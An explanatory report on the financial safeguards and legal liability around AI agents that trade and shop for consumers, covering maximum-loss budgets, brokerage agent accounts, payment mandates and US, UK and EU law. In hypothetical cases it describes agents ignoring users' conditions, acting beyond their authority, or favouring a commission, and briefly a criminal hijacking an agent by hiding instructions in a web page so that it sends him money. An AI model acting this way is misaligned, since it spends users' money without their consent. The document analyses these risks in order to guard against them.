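A limit per transaction does not cap total losses, which can add up quickly when software does the trading. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the company's built-in agent before its release, lets a user set up automated tasks that run as often as every minute. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so such a task could run 390 times. If each run buys and sells $100 of an option and loses $1 to the gap between the buying and selling prices, the agent loses $390 a day and empties a $1,000 account on the third day, even though no order exceeds a $100 limit.

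Disconnecting an agent also does less than people might expect. Under the same agreement, it stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. If the agent orders $900 of shares at 11 p.m. for the next morning and its user disconnects it at midnight, the order will still go through when the market opens unless she cancels it herself. Disconnecting can also remove a protection, because an agent that was going to sell her shares if they fell below $40 will no longer do so. A better stop button would list the open orders and positions and let her choose what to do with each.

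Delaying an AI agent's transactions works better for purchases than for trades. If a card issuer held an agent's purchases for an hour and notified the user, she could cancel an unwanted subscription at little cost. An hour's wait to sell falling shares could cost her more than the mistakes it prevented.

### How a $90 charge can break a $1,000 budget

Suppose a user gives a shopping agent a $1,000 budget and a $100 limit per purchase, but the payment software checks only the per-purchase limit. Eleven purchases of $99 would all pass, and she would have spent $1,089. A 12-month contract at $90 a month would also pass, and it would commit her to $1,080.

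A running total would stop the eleventh purchase but not the contract, because only $90 has left her account when the agent signs. A budget that renews each month is worse, because with $1,000 a month the agent could sign eleven of these contracts in the first month for $990 and commit her to $11,880 over the year.

To keep the total within the budget, the software has to count what each commitment could eventually cost. Let B be the budget, S the money already spent or lost, M the most that all open commitments could still cost, and m the maximum loss on the new one. The software lets the agent go ahead only if

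S + M + m ≤ B

No commitment can cost the user more than its maximum, so her total loss can't exceed the sum of the maximums, which must stay within her budget. The software refuses any commitment without a maximum because it would make that sum unlimited.

Starting from an untouched budget, except in the second row, the two checks give these results:

| Request | Charge today | Maximum loss | $100 limit | Maximum-loss rule |
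|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $99 purchase | $99 | $99 | Passes | Passes |
| The same, after ten others | $99 | $99, for a total of $1,089 | Passes | Refused |
| 12-month contract at $90 a month | $90 | $1,080 | Passes | Refused |
| Two-month contract at $90 a month | $90 | $180 | Passes | Passes |
| Free trial, then $90 a month until cancelled | $0 | None | Passes | Refused |
| Uncovered call sold for $200 | $200 received | None | Passes | Refused |
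| A $400 suitcase | $400 | $400 | Refused | Passes |

A spending limit misses the most dangerous requests, because they cost nothing today or bring money in. A $100 limit would also flag the suitcase, which doesn't threaten the user's budget, though she may have good reasons to want a say in any purchase over that amount.

The check also needs to reserve money before an order goes out. If $150 remains and the agent requests two $90 purchases in the same second, each fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. The check has to run outside the AI model, at the brokerage, card issuer or wallet provider, because a budget that exists only in the agent's instructions can be lost, as Summer Yue's instruction about her email was.

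The rule fails if the software gets the maximum loss wrong. The bull put spread with a supposed maximum loss of $380 could lose $4,880 if one half expired on a Friday and the share became worthless over the weekend. The software should use $4,880 as the maximum unless the broker guarantees to close both halves in time. Software that assumed the price of oil could not fall below zero would have allowed contracts in April 2020 that cost their buyers far more than the agreed price.

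### What the rule blocks

The rule doesn't reduce the number of shares an agent can buy outright. An agent with $1,000 can buy 20 shares at $48 under the rule, and it couldn't afford a twenty-first without it. The rule does restrict the agent when commitments are unlikely to reach their maximum, or can't all reach it together.

Refundable bookings are a common example. An agent might reserve two hotels at $400 each, planning to cancel one, and a $300 flight. The user expects to pay $700, but the rule counts $1,100 and blocks the last booking. The software could leave the hotel to be cancelled out of the total, but then the user would stay within budget only if the agent cancelled it.

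The rule also blocks safe combinations if the software checks each order separately. Suppose the agent buys 100 shares at $9 and then tries to sell a call on them with a $10 strike price for $40. The call alone has no maximum loss, but the most the call and shares can lose together is $860, so the software should assess the whole account. It must then check sales as well as purchases, because selling the shares later would bring in cash and look cautious but leave the call uncovered.

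Separate risks are the hardest case. An agent might have ten useful commitments to make, each for $200 and with a 1% chance of a total loss, but the rule allows only five. If the losses are independent, the chance that they would exceed $1,000 across all ten is about one in five billion, so the rule blocks half of the agent's useful actions to prevent a loss that will practically never happen. But if one event would cause all ten losses, as the Texas storm hit all of Griddy's customers, the chance is one in a hundred. A few years without losses can't show whether the risks are independent, so most households would probably do better with the strict version.

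A refusal doesn't have to be final, either. The software can tell the user that a contract could cost $1,080, that she has $1,000 left, and that she can approve or decline it. It would ask her far less often than if she had to approve every purchase, and each request would include the figure she needs.

### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, generalize such boundaries as a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if it is what the user meant, rests on permitted and current information, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. At the boundary, the agent must ask. Outside it, the agent must pass the decision to a person or do nothing.

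Their main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone on domestic flights in the same cabin that cost up to $200 more, using fares less than 15 minutes old. Even then, it may only hold the fare and draft a message about the change, and may not buy the ticket on its own.

Armesto and Kolb point out that a series of permitted steps can still be forbidden as a whole. Six rebookings that each cost $190 extra all satisfy the $200 condition, but together they cost $1,140 extra. The framework therefore adds a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover cumulative risk, the order of the steps and whether someone can reverse them. The maximum-loss rule is one such condition, expressed in money.

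They also show that making the tests stricter can only shrink the envelope, but that this guarantee fails if someone adds new tools or kinds of action. This matters for consumers because companies keep adding products. If a user authorizes an agent to buy only shares, and the brokerage later lets agents trade options, her original permission should not cover options.

Another version of the envelope allows some uncertainty about whether an action passes the tests, but less when the stakes are higher. This works for choices such as which seat to book, but it is a poor substitute for a cap on losses. At a 99% confidence threshold, up to ten in every thousand actions could fall outside the agent's authority, and a single uncovered call among them could cost more than everything else combined.

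The framework is a proposal, and Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that builds such systems, report no experiment. They caution that "authorized" means only that an action complies with the stated policy. If a user permits uncovered calls, those calls are authorized, however unwise they are.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood has put several of these controls into a product for ordinary investors. About 200,000 customers have opened agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, according to Finder. When Robinhood published its second-quarter results, it reported that nearly 100,000 customers had agent accounts, holding a little over $100 million in total. That is about $1,000 per customer, the same as the budget in the example.

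The agent can trade only with the money in a dedicated account, which protects the customer's other money but not her privacy. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an outside agent, one she connects herself, can also read the balances, positions and order history in all her other accounts.

According to Robinhood's early guide, *Trading with your agent*, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought. Finder reports that they can now trade options and cryptocurrency too. They can't trade futures, place an order that combines several options, or transfer cryptocurrency to someone else. The ban on transfers would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's mistake.

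Roberts notes that users of the built-in agents can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. The dedicated account acts as a cumulative cap and approvals add a further check, so a customer who buys shares outright is fairly well protected against losing more than she deposited.

#### Approvals that are easy to turn off

Robinhood announced in September that approvals for its built-in agents appear during setup and are on by default, but customers can change the setting at any time. The company also plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a strategy around the clock, and suggests running one overnight. Customers who want a loop to trade while they sleep will have to turn approvals off, so the default is likely to protect people mainly until they try Loops.

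Customers with outside agents have less protection. Finder says Robinhood is still rolling out the approval setting for these agents and some customers don't have it yet. Those customers can tell the agent to show them each order first, but this safeguard depends on the agent remembering and following the instruction.

Robinhood's built-in trading agents need the user's approval by default, but its credit card for agents does not. Cardholders who want to approve each purchase have to opt in (Robinhood, 2026). This default may be sensible for groceries, but a 12-month contract can start with a charge no larger than a grocery bill.

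#### Whether losses can exceed the deposit

A customer can't easily tell whether the money in her agent account is the most she can lose. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, describes the account as limiting the agent to the capital the user allocates. That describes how much the agent can spend, not how much the user can owe.

Borrowing is one way a user could lose more than she deposits. Suppose she deposits $2,000 for an agent to trade, and the agent borrows another $2,000 on margin and buys $4,000 of shares. If the shares fall 60% overnight, they are worth $1,600. She still owes $2,000, so she has lost her whole deposit and another $400.

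The employee agreement allows agent accounts with margin and warns that they can lose more than the initial investment. It also tells testers, "Do not deposit more than you are prepared to lose." An employee who followed that advice could still lose more than she was prepared to if she opened a margin account. These terms were for a test, and the public product may work differently. Robinhood's public overview and product page do not state whether customers' agent accounts can use margin.

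It is also unclear whether agents can sell options. Finder, summarizing Robinhood's documentation, says that agents can place "long equities, options and crypto orders". If "long" applies to the options as well as the shares, agents can only buy options, and the most they can lose on an option is the price paid for it. If it applies only to the shares, agents may be able to sell options too. On the product page, Robinhood repeats its general warning about complex options strategies but doesn't say whether agents can use any of them.

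The ban on combined orders rules out spreads. If an agent could sell single options, it would therefore have to sell one and buy the protective option separately, leaving its user exposed between the two trades.

A customer would have to combine the terms for agent accounts with other documents to work out her maximum loss. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* lists a margin agreement updated in July 2026 and an options agreement updated in August. Employees who tested the built-in agent had to confirm that they had carefully reviewed nine further documents. Robinhood knows which products each account can trade, so it could tell the customer her maximum loss in one sentence.

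#### Warnings that reach only the software

The app can show a customer a warning before she places an order by hand, but she may never see it when an agent trades with approvals off. According to the employee agreement, users of automated trading may miss information they would normally see, including quotes, disclosures and confirmations, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". The information remains available in the account, and the user accepts responsibility for looking it up, but by then the trade has gone through. The public overview warns that an agent can trade without confirmation but does not mention missed disclosures.

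Robinhood's early guide describes one tool that lets an agent simulate an order and see any warnings, and a separate tool that places the order. The user learns of a warning only if the agent passes it on. A brokerage could instead send the warning directly to the user and hold the order until she replies, at least when she could lose more than her deposit.

### Futures at Webull and drafts at Interactive Brokers

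The brokerage Webull offers a wider range of products through a tool that developers can build into AI agents. The tool trades stocks, options, futures, cryptocurrencies and event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. All Webull's US clients can also connect an agent that places orders from plain-language instructions, according to Finance Magnates' *Webull Lets US Retail Traders Place Trades via Natural Language*.

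With futures, the list of permitted products matters more than any spending limit. Someone who sells a futures contract has no maximum loss, because the price can keep rising, and even a buyer can lose more than the original contract price if the price falls below zero. Under the maximum-loss rule, the software would block most futures unless the broker promised to absorb losses beyond the deposit, as European firms must do with contracts for difference.

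Webull has not said what it will eventually let an agent do without a new instruction from the customer. TBBW's *Webull CEO* reports that Anthony Denier, who runs the US business, sees it as an unresolved regulatory question whether the agent, in some of these uses, is carrying out a customer's decision or making an investment decision itself. The question also matters for consent, because a customer who tells an agent to find good trades in futures has not chosen her exposure the way she would by telling it to buy ten shares of a named company.

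Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lets an AI system study a customer's portfolio and draft trade instructions, which she opens when she is ready to trade. The agent can't trade overnight, but it also can't commit her to anything while she is away. She still needs to understand the draft.

### Mandates in payment protocols

Payment systems such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attach signed mandates to an agent's purchases. In the version of AP2 Google published in 2025, a shopper who is present signs a mandate for the exact contents of her cart. If she will be absent, she signs one in advance that sets out what the agent may buy, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date.

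A signature makes the conditions hard to alter, and the seller can check that a purchase meets them. But a seller normally sees only its own sale. Eleven sellers could each hold a valid mandate for a $99 purchase without any of them knowing that the total exceeded the shopper's $1,000 budget. Only a company that sees all the purchases, such as the card issuer or wallet provider, can add them up and reserve the money.

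For the 12-month contract, a mandate for "$90" would match the first charge but omit the other eleven. To support the maximum-loss rule, a mandate would need to record the total commitment, its end date and whether it renews automatically. If the seller can't supply a total, the wallet should treat the purchase as having no maximum.

### What a user should see before she grants authority

Robinhood's public pages warn of "the possible loss of your entire investment". This is correct for shares bought outright, but nearly every investment carries a similar warning, and it doesn't give the user an amount. A brokerage can calculate the amount from the account's balance and settings. For a $1,000 account that can only buy shares and options outright, it could display:

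> The most this agent can lose is $1,000, all the money in this account. Tapping Disconnect stops the agent but does not cancel open orders, which you then need to cancel separately.

If the user later allowed futures, the first sentence would have to change:

> This agent can trade futures. You could owe more than the money in this account, and there is no upper limit.

The mortgage research gives some reason to think this would help, although many people failed to identify the highest payment even on the better forms. Two or three sentences about one account should be easier to understand than a mortgage form, but nobody appears to have tested them on people authorizing an AI agent.

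Brokerages could ask the user which of three amounts is the most she could lose. If she picks the wrong one, the agent doesn't start. She can guess until she gets it right, so passing the check is weak evidence that she understands. But if the check showed that most new customers get the answer wrong the first time, the brokerage could hardly claim that its disclosure was clear.

The user should see the figure when the maximum changes, for example when she adds money, turns on margin or permits a new product. A message in her inbox is not a substitute. Under Robinhood's employee agreement, a notice counts as received when the company sends or posts it, even if the user never opens it. That rule may work for delivering documents, but delivery under it isn't evidence that she knew what she might lose.

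### Defaults that should be hard to change

A default protects people only while they keep it, and some are worth more effort to protect than others. One sensible arrangement would make it easy for a user to reduce her exposure and harder to increase it:

| Change | Proposed procedure |
|---|---|
| Lower the budget, turn approvals on or disconnect | Immediate, with one tap |
| Turn approvals off within a fixed budget | Immediate, after the app displays the maximum loss |
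| Raise the budget | Takes effect the next day |
| Allow a new product with a known maximum | A separate choice, off by default |
| Allow borrowing or a product with no maximum | Unavailable to agents, or only after a separate application |
| Any increase requested by the agent itself | Refused |

Users who face dozens of approval requests a day often stop reading them, which is a reason to let people turn approvals off easily, even though Robinhood treats them as a main safeguard. If the maximum-loss rule works, someone who turns approvals off can lose at most her budget. If her losses are unlimited, approvals are weak protection even when they are on. Zhang and Xu would keep a separate confirmation for irreversible financial transfers. This seems right for large transfers, because she is more likely to read a confirmation she sees only twice a year.

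An expiry date would help with forgotten permissions. If the agent's authority lapsed after 90 days, the user would have to look at the maximum loss again and decide whether she still wanted the agent. But the agent might stop at a bad moment, so it should warn her beforehand and not open positions that need attention after its authority ends.

Paternalism is a weaker objection to these limits than to the Texas ban, because they apply only to the agent. A user whose agent can't sell an uncovered call can still apply to sell one herself. If she has to wait a day for a higher budget and a $1,150 flight is about to sell out, she can buy the ticket herself. The limits most hurt people whose strategies depend on speed and people who rely on an agent because a disability makes the app hard to use.

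### How to test the controls

Companies already use separate accounts, spending limits, approvals and stop buttons, but that doesn't show that these measures prevent large losses. The maximum-loss rule, the one-question check and the next-day delay are proposals. Yan's experiment gives a reason not to assume that rules set in advance will work. However, its participants had to decide for themselves which actions to restrict, while a brokerage could apply the maximum-loss rule for everyone.

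Armesto and Kolb suggest measures that would make a fair test possible, including the share of unauthorized actions that an agent carries out without asking and the share of cases in which it asks unnecessarily. The second matters because an agent that always asks is safe but useless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 transactions, 20 of which would break the user's budget. The rule stops 18 of these and 60 harmless ones to ask the user. It misses 10% of the dangerous transactions and interrupts her unnecessarily in 6% of all cases. Of the 78 questions she receives, 18 (about 23%) are about transactions that would break her budget.

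Whether that is a good result depends on the two transactions that got through. If they cost her $50 each, she might prefer a looser rule with fewer questions. If one was an uncovered call, the rule failed at its main task. A test should therefore report the largest loss as well as the percentages. Brokerages could start by testing the rule on past requests, which would put no one's money at risk. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did, so the company could count the losses the rule would have stopped and the good trades it would have blocked.

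## Who bears the loss when an authorized agent goes wrong

Even good controls won't prevent every loss, and someone has to pay for the rest. Suppose a user tells her AI agent to "find a good deal" on a hotel for a holiday in June. The agent books a nonrefundable six-night stay for $1,200, although the same room was available for $1,320 with free cancellation. She then finds she can't travel, and the hotel keeps the money.

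Whether this was a good deal depends on how likely she was to cancel, which the agent may not have known. The nonrefundable rate costs $1,200 whatever happens, while the refundable one costs $1,320 if she travels and nothing if she cancels. The refundable room is cheaper on average if she has more than about a 9% chance of canceling.

The law may treat the loss differently in three versions of this case:

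- **The ignored condition.** She told the agent to book only refundable rooms, so it acted outside its authority.
- **The unasked question.** She never mentioned refunds. Her employer hadn't approved her leave yet, and she would have refused the booking if the agent had checked with her. It arguably acted within its authority but against her wishes.
- **The broken leg.** Her leave was settled and she wanted the cheaper rate, but she was injured a week before the trip. The agent did what she wanted, and it turned out badly.

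Under ordinary agency law, the user bears the loss from the broken leg, and an agent that ignores a condition has no actual authority. The case of the unasked question is harder. A human assistant would have authority if he reasonably believed that the user would want the lower price. He could hardly claim to believe that if he had read her email asking for leave and knew that nobody had replied. Many AI agents can read their users' email too, but the law has no settled way to decide what a program "reasonably believed". Goodwin expects courts to decide such disputes between users and agent providers case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

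### Whether the hotel can keep the money

The hotel has a strong claim in most versions. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted. Under this law, two automated systems can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The act lets people undo some of their own mistakes when dealing with a seller's automated system, but it has no similar provision for mistakes by their software.

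If the agent ignored a condition, the hotel can still argue that the agent had apparent authority, because the hotel saw a valid card and an ordinary booking. That argument fails if the hotel also received a signed mandate limiting the agent to refundable rooms. Sending the user's limits to the seller therefore helps to enforce them, and can also move the loss to a seller who disregards them.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

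Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what people owe for unauthorized transfers. If a thief had booked the hotel with the user's stolen debit card, she would owe at most $50 if she told her bank within two business days of discovering the theft. If she missed that deadline but reported it within 60 days of the statement, she would owe at most $500. After that, her liability for further transfers has no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

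She may be worse off if her own agent made the booking. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. But this excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave her "access device", such as a card or password, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. For example, the official commentary holds a consumer fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the permission she gave. If an AI agent falls under this exception, she owes all $1,200 even though the agent ignored her condition.

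It is unclear whether software can count as such a recipient, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and a program is neither. Even if it can't, a bank has two obvious ways to fit the agent into the rule, and the user bears the loss under both. The bank can treat the agent as her tool, in which case she started the transfer herself, or it can treat the company that runs the agent as the person to whom she gave her card.

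She has a better argument if she never handed over her card details. Some payment firms are developing tokens that only an agent can use. The regulation describes an access device as something the *consumer* may use to start transfers, so an agent's token arguably isn't one. If it isn't, the exception would not apply, and the bank would have to prove that the agent had actual authority. No court appears to have ruled on this.

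A criminal might also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page that make the agent send him money. Regulation E protects consumers whose access device someone obtains by fraud or robbery, but this criminal misdirected software that already had the card rather than obtaining it himself. The user can argue that the criminal, not her agent's provider, started the transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the open questions.

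Goodwin considers the division of losses between users and banks largely settled in the banks' favour. This seems right for someone who types her card number into an agent, but too confident for cases involving tokens or hijacking. The Consumer Bankers Association also describes the exception as a possible gap in consumer protection, which is telling because its members would benefit from a broad reading. The association thinks immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary, and suggests that the industry consider private rules instead.

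In the meantime, a user who wants to cut off an agent should tell her bank and also disconnect the agent in its app, because the exception applies until the bank learns that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized.

### Credit cards and networks' promises

Credit card rules protect the user slightly more. Under Regulation Z, she owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and the card issuer must prove that whoever used the card had authority. But apparent authority is enough, so she may still be liable for charges made by an agent that exceeded its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association also cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorized use because he had benefited from the arrangement.

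A cardholder can also dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help if the hotel had advertised free cancellation and then refused a refund, but not in any of the three versions, because the hotel kept the room available on the terms it had stated. Goodwin warns that people who dislike what their agent chose have an incentive to report it as a failure of delivery. If such a claim succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss. A large hotel chain may be able to pass the loss to the agent's provider by contract, but a small guesthouse probably can't.

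The major US card networks, including American Express and Visa, promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized transactions. Their promises go beyond the law, which can leave a customer owing $50 or more. They cover a thief's purchases well, but in the hotel case they raise the same dispute about whether the agent had authority. They don't cover poor choices by an agent that had authority.

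Visa has also made rules for companies that offer agent payments. According to Goodwin, such a company must register with the network, verify the user's instructions, apply controls that match the permission she gave and keep records of each transaction. These duties should make it less common for a user's conditions to be ignored, and easier to prove when they are. But following the rules does not protect the company from a claim by its own customer.

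The agent's choice of payment method may determine who bears the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to use new payment systems based on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. These systems may charge sellers less than card networks but offer no right to dispute a purchase. Suppose the hotel takes 1% off for paying this way. An agent looking for a good deal would take the discount, which would save its user $12 but might give up her best chance of recovering $1,200. She is unlikely to think of the payment method when she sets conditions for a hotel booking.

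### Brokers' terms and the unanswered questions to the SEC

Regulation E generally doesn't cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so someone whose agent makes a bad trade has to rely on her brokerage contract and securities law.

Brokerages' contracts put the risk on customers. Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk" for their agents' orders, and that it does not control, supervise or audit the outside agents they connect. According to LexBlog, Robinhood treats an agent's investment decisions as the user's own. Finder found similar terms at two other brokerages, Webull and Public. Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes customers responsible for checking every order before it goes through. Public leaves customers to decide whether a strategy suits them.

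A broker can reasonably refuse to cover losses caused by software that a customer brought from elsewhere, because the broker doesn't control that software. That reason is much weaker when the agent is the broker's own. Yet the agreement for employees testing Robinhood's built-in agent also said that any gains and losses "are real and are yours".

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects up to $500,000 per customer, including $250,000 in cash. As Finder points out, it replaces assets that go missing when a brokerage fails. It does not cover a fall in the value of an investment or an unsuitable trade, whoever chose it.

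Brokers can't use these terms to escape securities law, because a contract term that waives compliance with it is void. But it can be hard to know which duties apply. When a US broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, it must act in the customer's best interest. A broker that only carries out an outside agent's order can argue that it recommended nothing, but that argument would be hard to make if the broker's own agent picked the investment.

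FINRA has described the risks of AI agents but has not settled who pays when they cause losses. On 27 January 2026 it published a post on AI agents, including ones that execute trades. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that the risks FINRA identified include agents acting beyond their intended scope and authority. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider tracking agents' decisions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person should oversee them. These suggestions give customers no new right to compensation.

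In June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives put the liability question to the SEC. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Foster (2026), contains 13 questions. Several concern who is responsible:

- whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties
- what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for ordinary investors
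- when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser
- whether agents, or the companies behind them, must act in the user's best interest

They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended protections such as funding limits, trade approvals and a process for customer disputes. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software. The members asked for answers by 31 July 2026, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. American investors are trading through agents under terms that put every loss on them, and the SEC has not explained the limits on such terms.

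### A duty of loyalty

Some proposals would give an agent's provider duties to its users like those of a trustee or financial adviser. The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Warner's office, would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that developers and companies offering consumer agents should owe a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare.

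The duty of loyalty matters if the agent's provider earns commission. Suppose the hotel pays the provider $100 for a non-refundable booking and nothing for a refundable one. An agent that chose the cheaper, non-refundable room because of the commission would breach that duty, even though the lower price could seem to justify the choice. The user would rarely discover the real reason on her own. Stanford HAI says no law requires developers to disclose such conflicts, although people at a Consumer Bankers Association conference thought that hiding them could already count as deception.

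However, a loyal agent can still choose badly. If it received no commission and just failed to ask about her leave, a duty of loyalty alone wouldn't get her money back. She would need a duty of care, under which the provider is liable for mistakes that a reasonably competent agent would have avoided. It would also help to decide in advance what competence requires, which could include the separate confirmation that Zhang and Xu propose for irreversible transfers.

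### Britain relies on existing duties

British regulators have said more about firms' responsibilities. The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones, especially the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm. The duty does not require a firm to prevent every loss. A firm can generally let a customer bear a risk inherent in its product if it reasonably believes the customer understood and accepted that risk.

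This fits the three versions fairly well, at least if a regulated firm runs the agent as part of a financial service. The firm could foresee that an agent might ignore a condition or make a large non-refundable payment without asking, so it should guard against both. It would have a good defence in the broken-leg version. A customer can't normally sue under the Consumer Duty, but she can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

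The protection is much less certain if she uses a general-purpose assistant from a technology company. Booking a hotel is not a financial service, and in the FCA's survey many people wrongly expected a formal route to redress for such tools. Ordinary consumer law may help, because a British trader must perform a service with reasonable care and skill and cannot remove that duty by contract. However, lawyers could dispute whether a particular agent is a service or merely software.

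#### What the Mills Review recommends

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change consumer finance. In his review, published in July 2026, Mills concludes that the overall framework is sound but rests on the assumption that a person approves each transaction. He warns that one-off consent may not be enough for software that keeps acting, and that customers may be harmed before they notice.

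Mills recommends that the FCA lead work on a framework for agents acting in financial services. Each agent would need a valid instruction and a mandate that firms can verify, stating its scope, its limits and how the customer can revoke it. The framework would also set out who is responsible for what and how firms should prove what an agent did. Mills would prefer to build these standards into Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms, because it covers savings, insurance and loans as well as payments. He admits that AI agents may become widespread before this is done.

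His review does not say who should pay the $1,200, but it explains why somebody has to decide. A bank that can't tell whether it will be liable for an outside agent's mistake will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. That would protect the bank but bring back the approval requests that people stop reading. Clear liability could therefore give users more freedom to delegate, even if it makes some firms pay for losses they now avoid.

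Mills also wants the FCA to review, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI tools to manage money and whether the boundary of regulation should move. His recommendations do not bind the FCA.

#### The November statement

The FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company built the AI. A business that calls itself a technology provider may still need the FCA's permission if its agent arranges credit, gives financial advice or provides payment services.

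Firms must prepare for customers who deal with them through agents. They should work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

In the hotel case, a cautious bank might refuse the payment. The user would keep her $1,200 but lose an agent that might have served her well on every other trip. The statement gives firms good reasons to plan for mistakes but leaves them to work out how to divide the cost.

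Payment law may still change. In March the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments need new or amended rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), by the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. The four regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November.

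AI shopping agents may weaken an existing British protection for credit card purchases. Under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, a card company shares responsibility if a seller breaks a contract or misrepresents what it sells, for most purchases between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? warns that a card company might deny such a claim if an agent stood between the customer and the seller, because the law requires a link between the customer, the card company and the seller. A user whose hotel closes before she arrives could then be worse off if an agent booked the room than if she had booked it herself.

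### Cancellation and surprise payments in European law

EU consumer law usually lets someone who buys online withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, regardless of what their agent was allowed to do. Britain has a similar rule. If the agent had signed its user up for a $1,200 online course that hadn't started, she could normally cancel it within that time, whether the agent had ignored a condition or merely failed to ask a question.

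The right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates, so she could not use it to recover the $1,200. The exception is reasonable because a hotel may be unable to resell a room that a guest cancels late. But it leaves customers with no easy legal way to cancel some of the contracts in which an agent's mistake is hardest to reverse.

A less familiar rule covers open-ended permission. Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a customer may be entitled to a refund of a payment started by or through the seller if her authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask her bank for the refund. Britain kept this rule too.

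The refund right is awkward to apply to an agent. The user asked for "a good deal" and named no amount, but her agent then authorized exactly $1,200. If the agent's authorization counts as hers, she loses the refund right. If only her own words count, she might succeed, provided that $1,200 was well above what she could have expected to pay. That would be hard to argue for six nights in a hotel, but easier if she had asked for a cheap room for one night and the agent had booked a suite.

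Under new EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation when defective software causes injury, damages property or destroys data. The rules do not cover purely financial loss, such as the cost of the hotel. Mills reports that the EU is also using its AI Act and new payment legislation to address how people authorize agents.

Singapore's authorities have also warned that people may be liable for what their AI agents do, depending on the circumstances and the applicable law, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

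### If the agent's provider guaranteed its work

A provider could promise to cover its agent's mistakes. For the hotel booking, the likely results under the existing rules and such a guarantee would be:

| Source of protection | Ignored condition | Unasked question | Broken leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E, if she handed over her debit card | She probably pays | She pays | She pays |
| Regulation Z | She pays if the agent had apparent authority | She probably pays | She pays |
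| Terms like Robinhood's, if enforceable | She pays | She pays | She pays |
| Duty of loyalty | Provider pays if a conflict of interest caused it | Same | She pays |
| Duty of care | Provider probably pays | Provider pays if a competent agent would have asked | She pays |
| European 14-day withdrawal right | She pays, because hotels are exempt | Same | Same |
| Guarantee against broken instructions | Provider pays | She pays | She pays |

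She pays for the broken leg in every row, which seems fair because she knew about the risk and took the saving. Travel insurance is a better way to cover that loss than a rule about AI agents.

Guaranteeing to cover users' losses when an agent breaks their instructions could be cheap for the provider. Suppose a provider makes 100,000 bookings a month, one in 1,000 breaks a user's explicit condition, and each of those costs the user $600 on average. The provider would pay $60,000 a month, or 60 cents per booking. It could check each claim by comparing the user's instruction with the contract.

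Covering every choice that a user dislikes would cost far more. If 2% of bookings led to claims averaging $300, the cost would be $6 per booking. Some of those users would have been happy with the room until their plans changed, and the provider couldn't easily tell them apart from people whose agent should have asked. The provider could avoid many of these disputes by having the agent ask before paying: "This room is $120 cheaper, but you can't get a refund. Do you want it?" If the user says yes, the provider has a record that she accepted the risk of this loss. If the agent never asks, the provider has a weaker case for making her bear it.

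Like the electricity company, the provider would also need reserves for an event that hits many customers at once. If a faulty update made the agent misread "refundable" in every booking for 24 hours, about 3,300 users could lose $600 each. The provider would then owe about $2 million, or nearly three years of payments at the usual rate.
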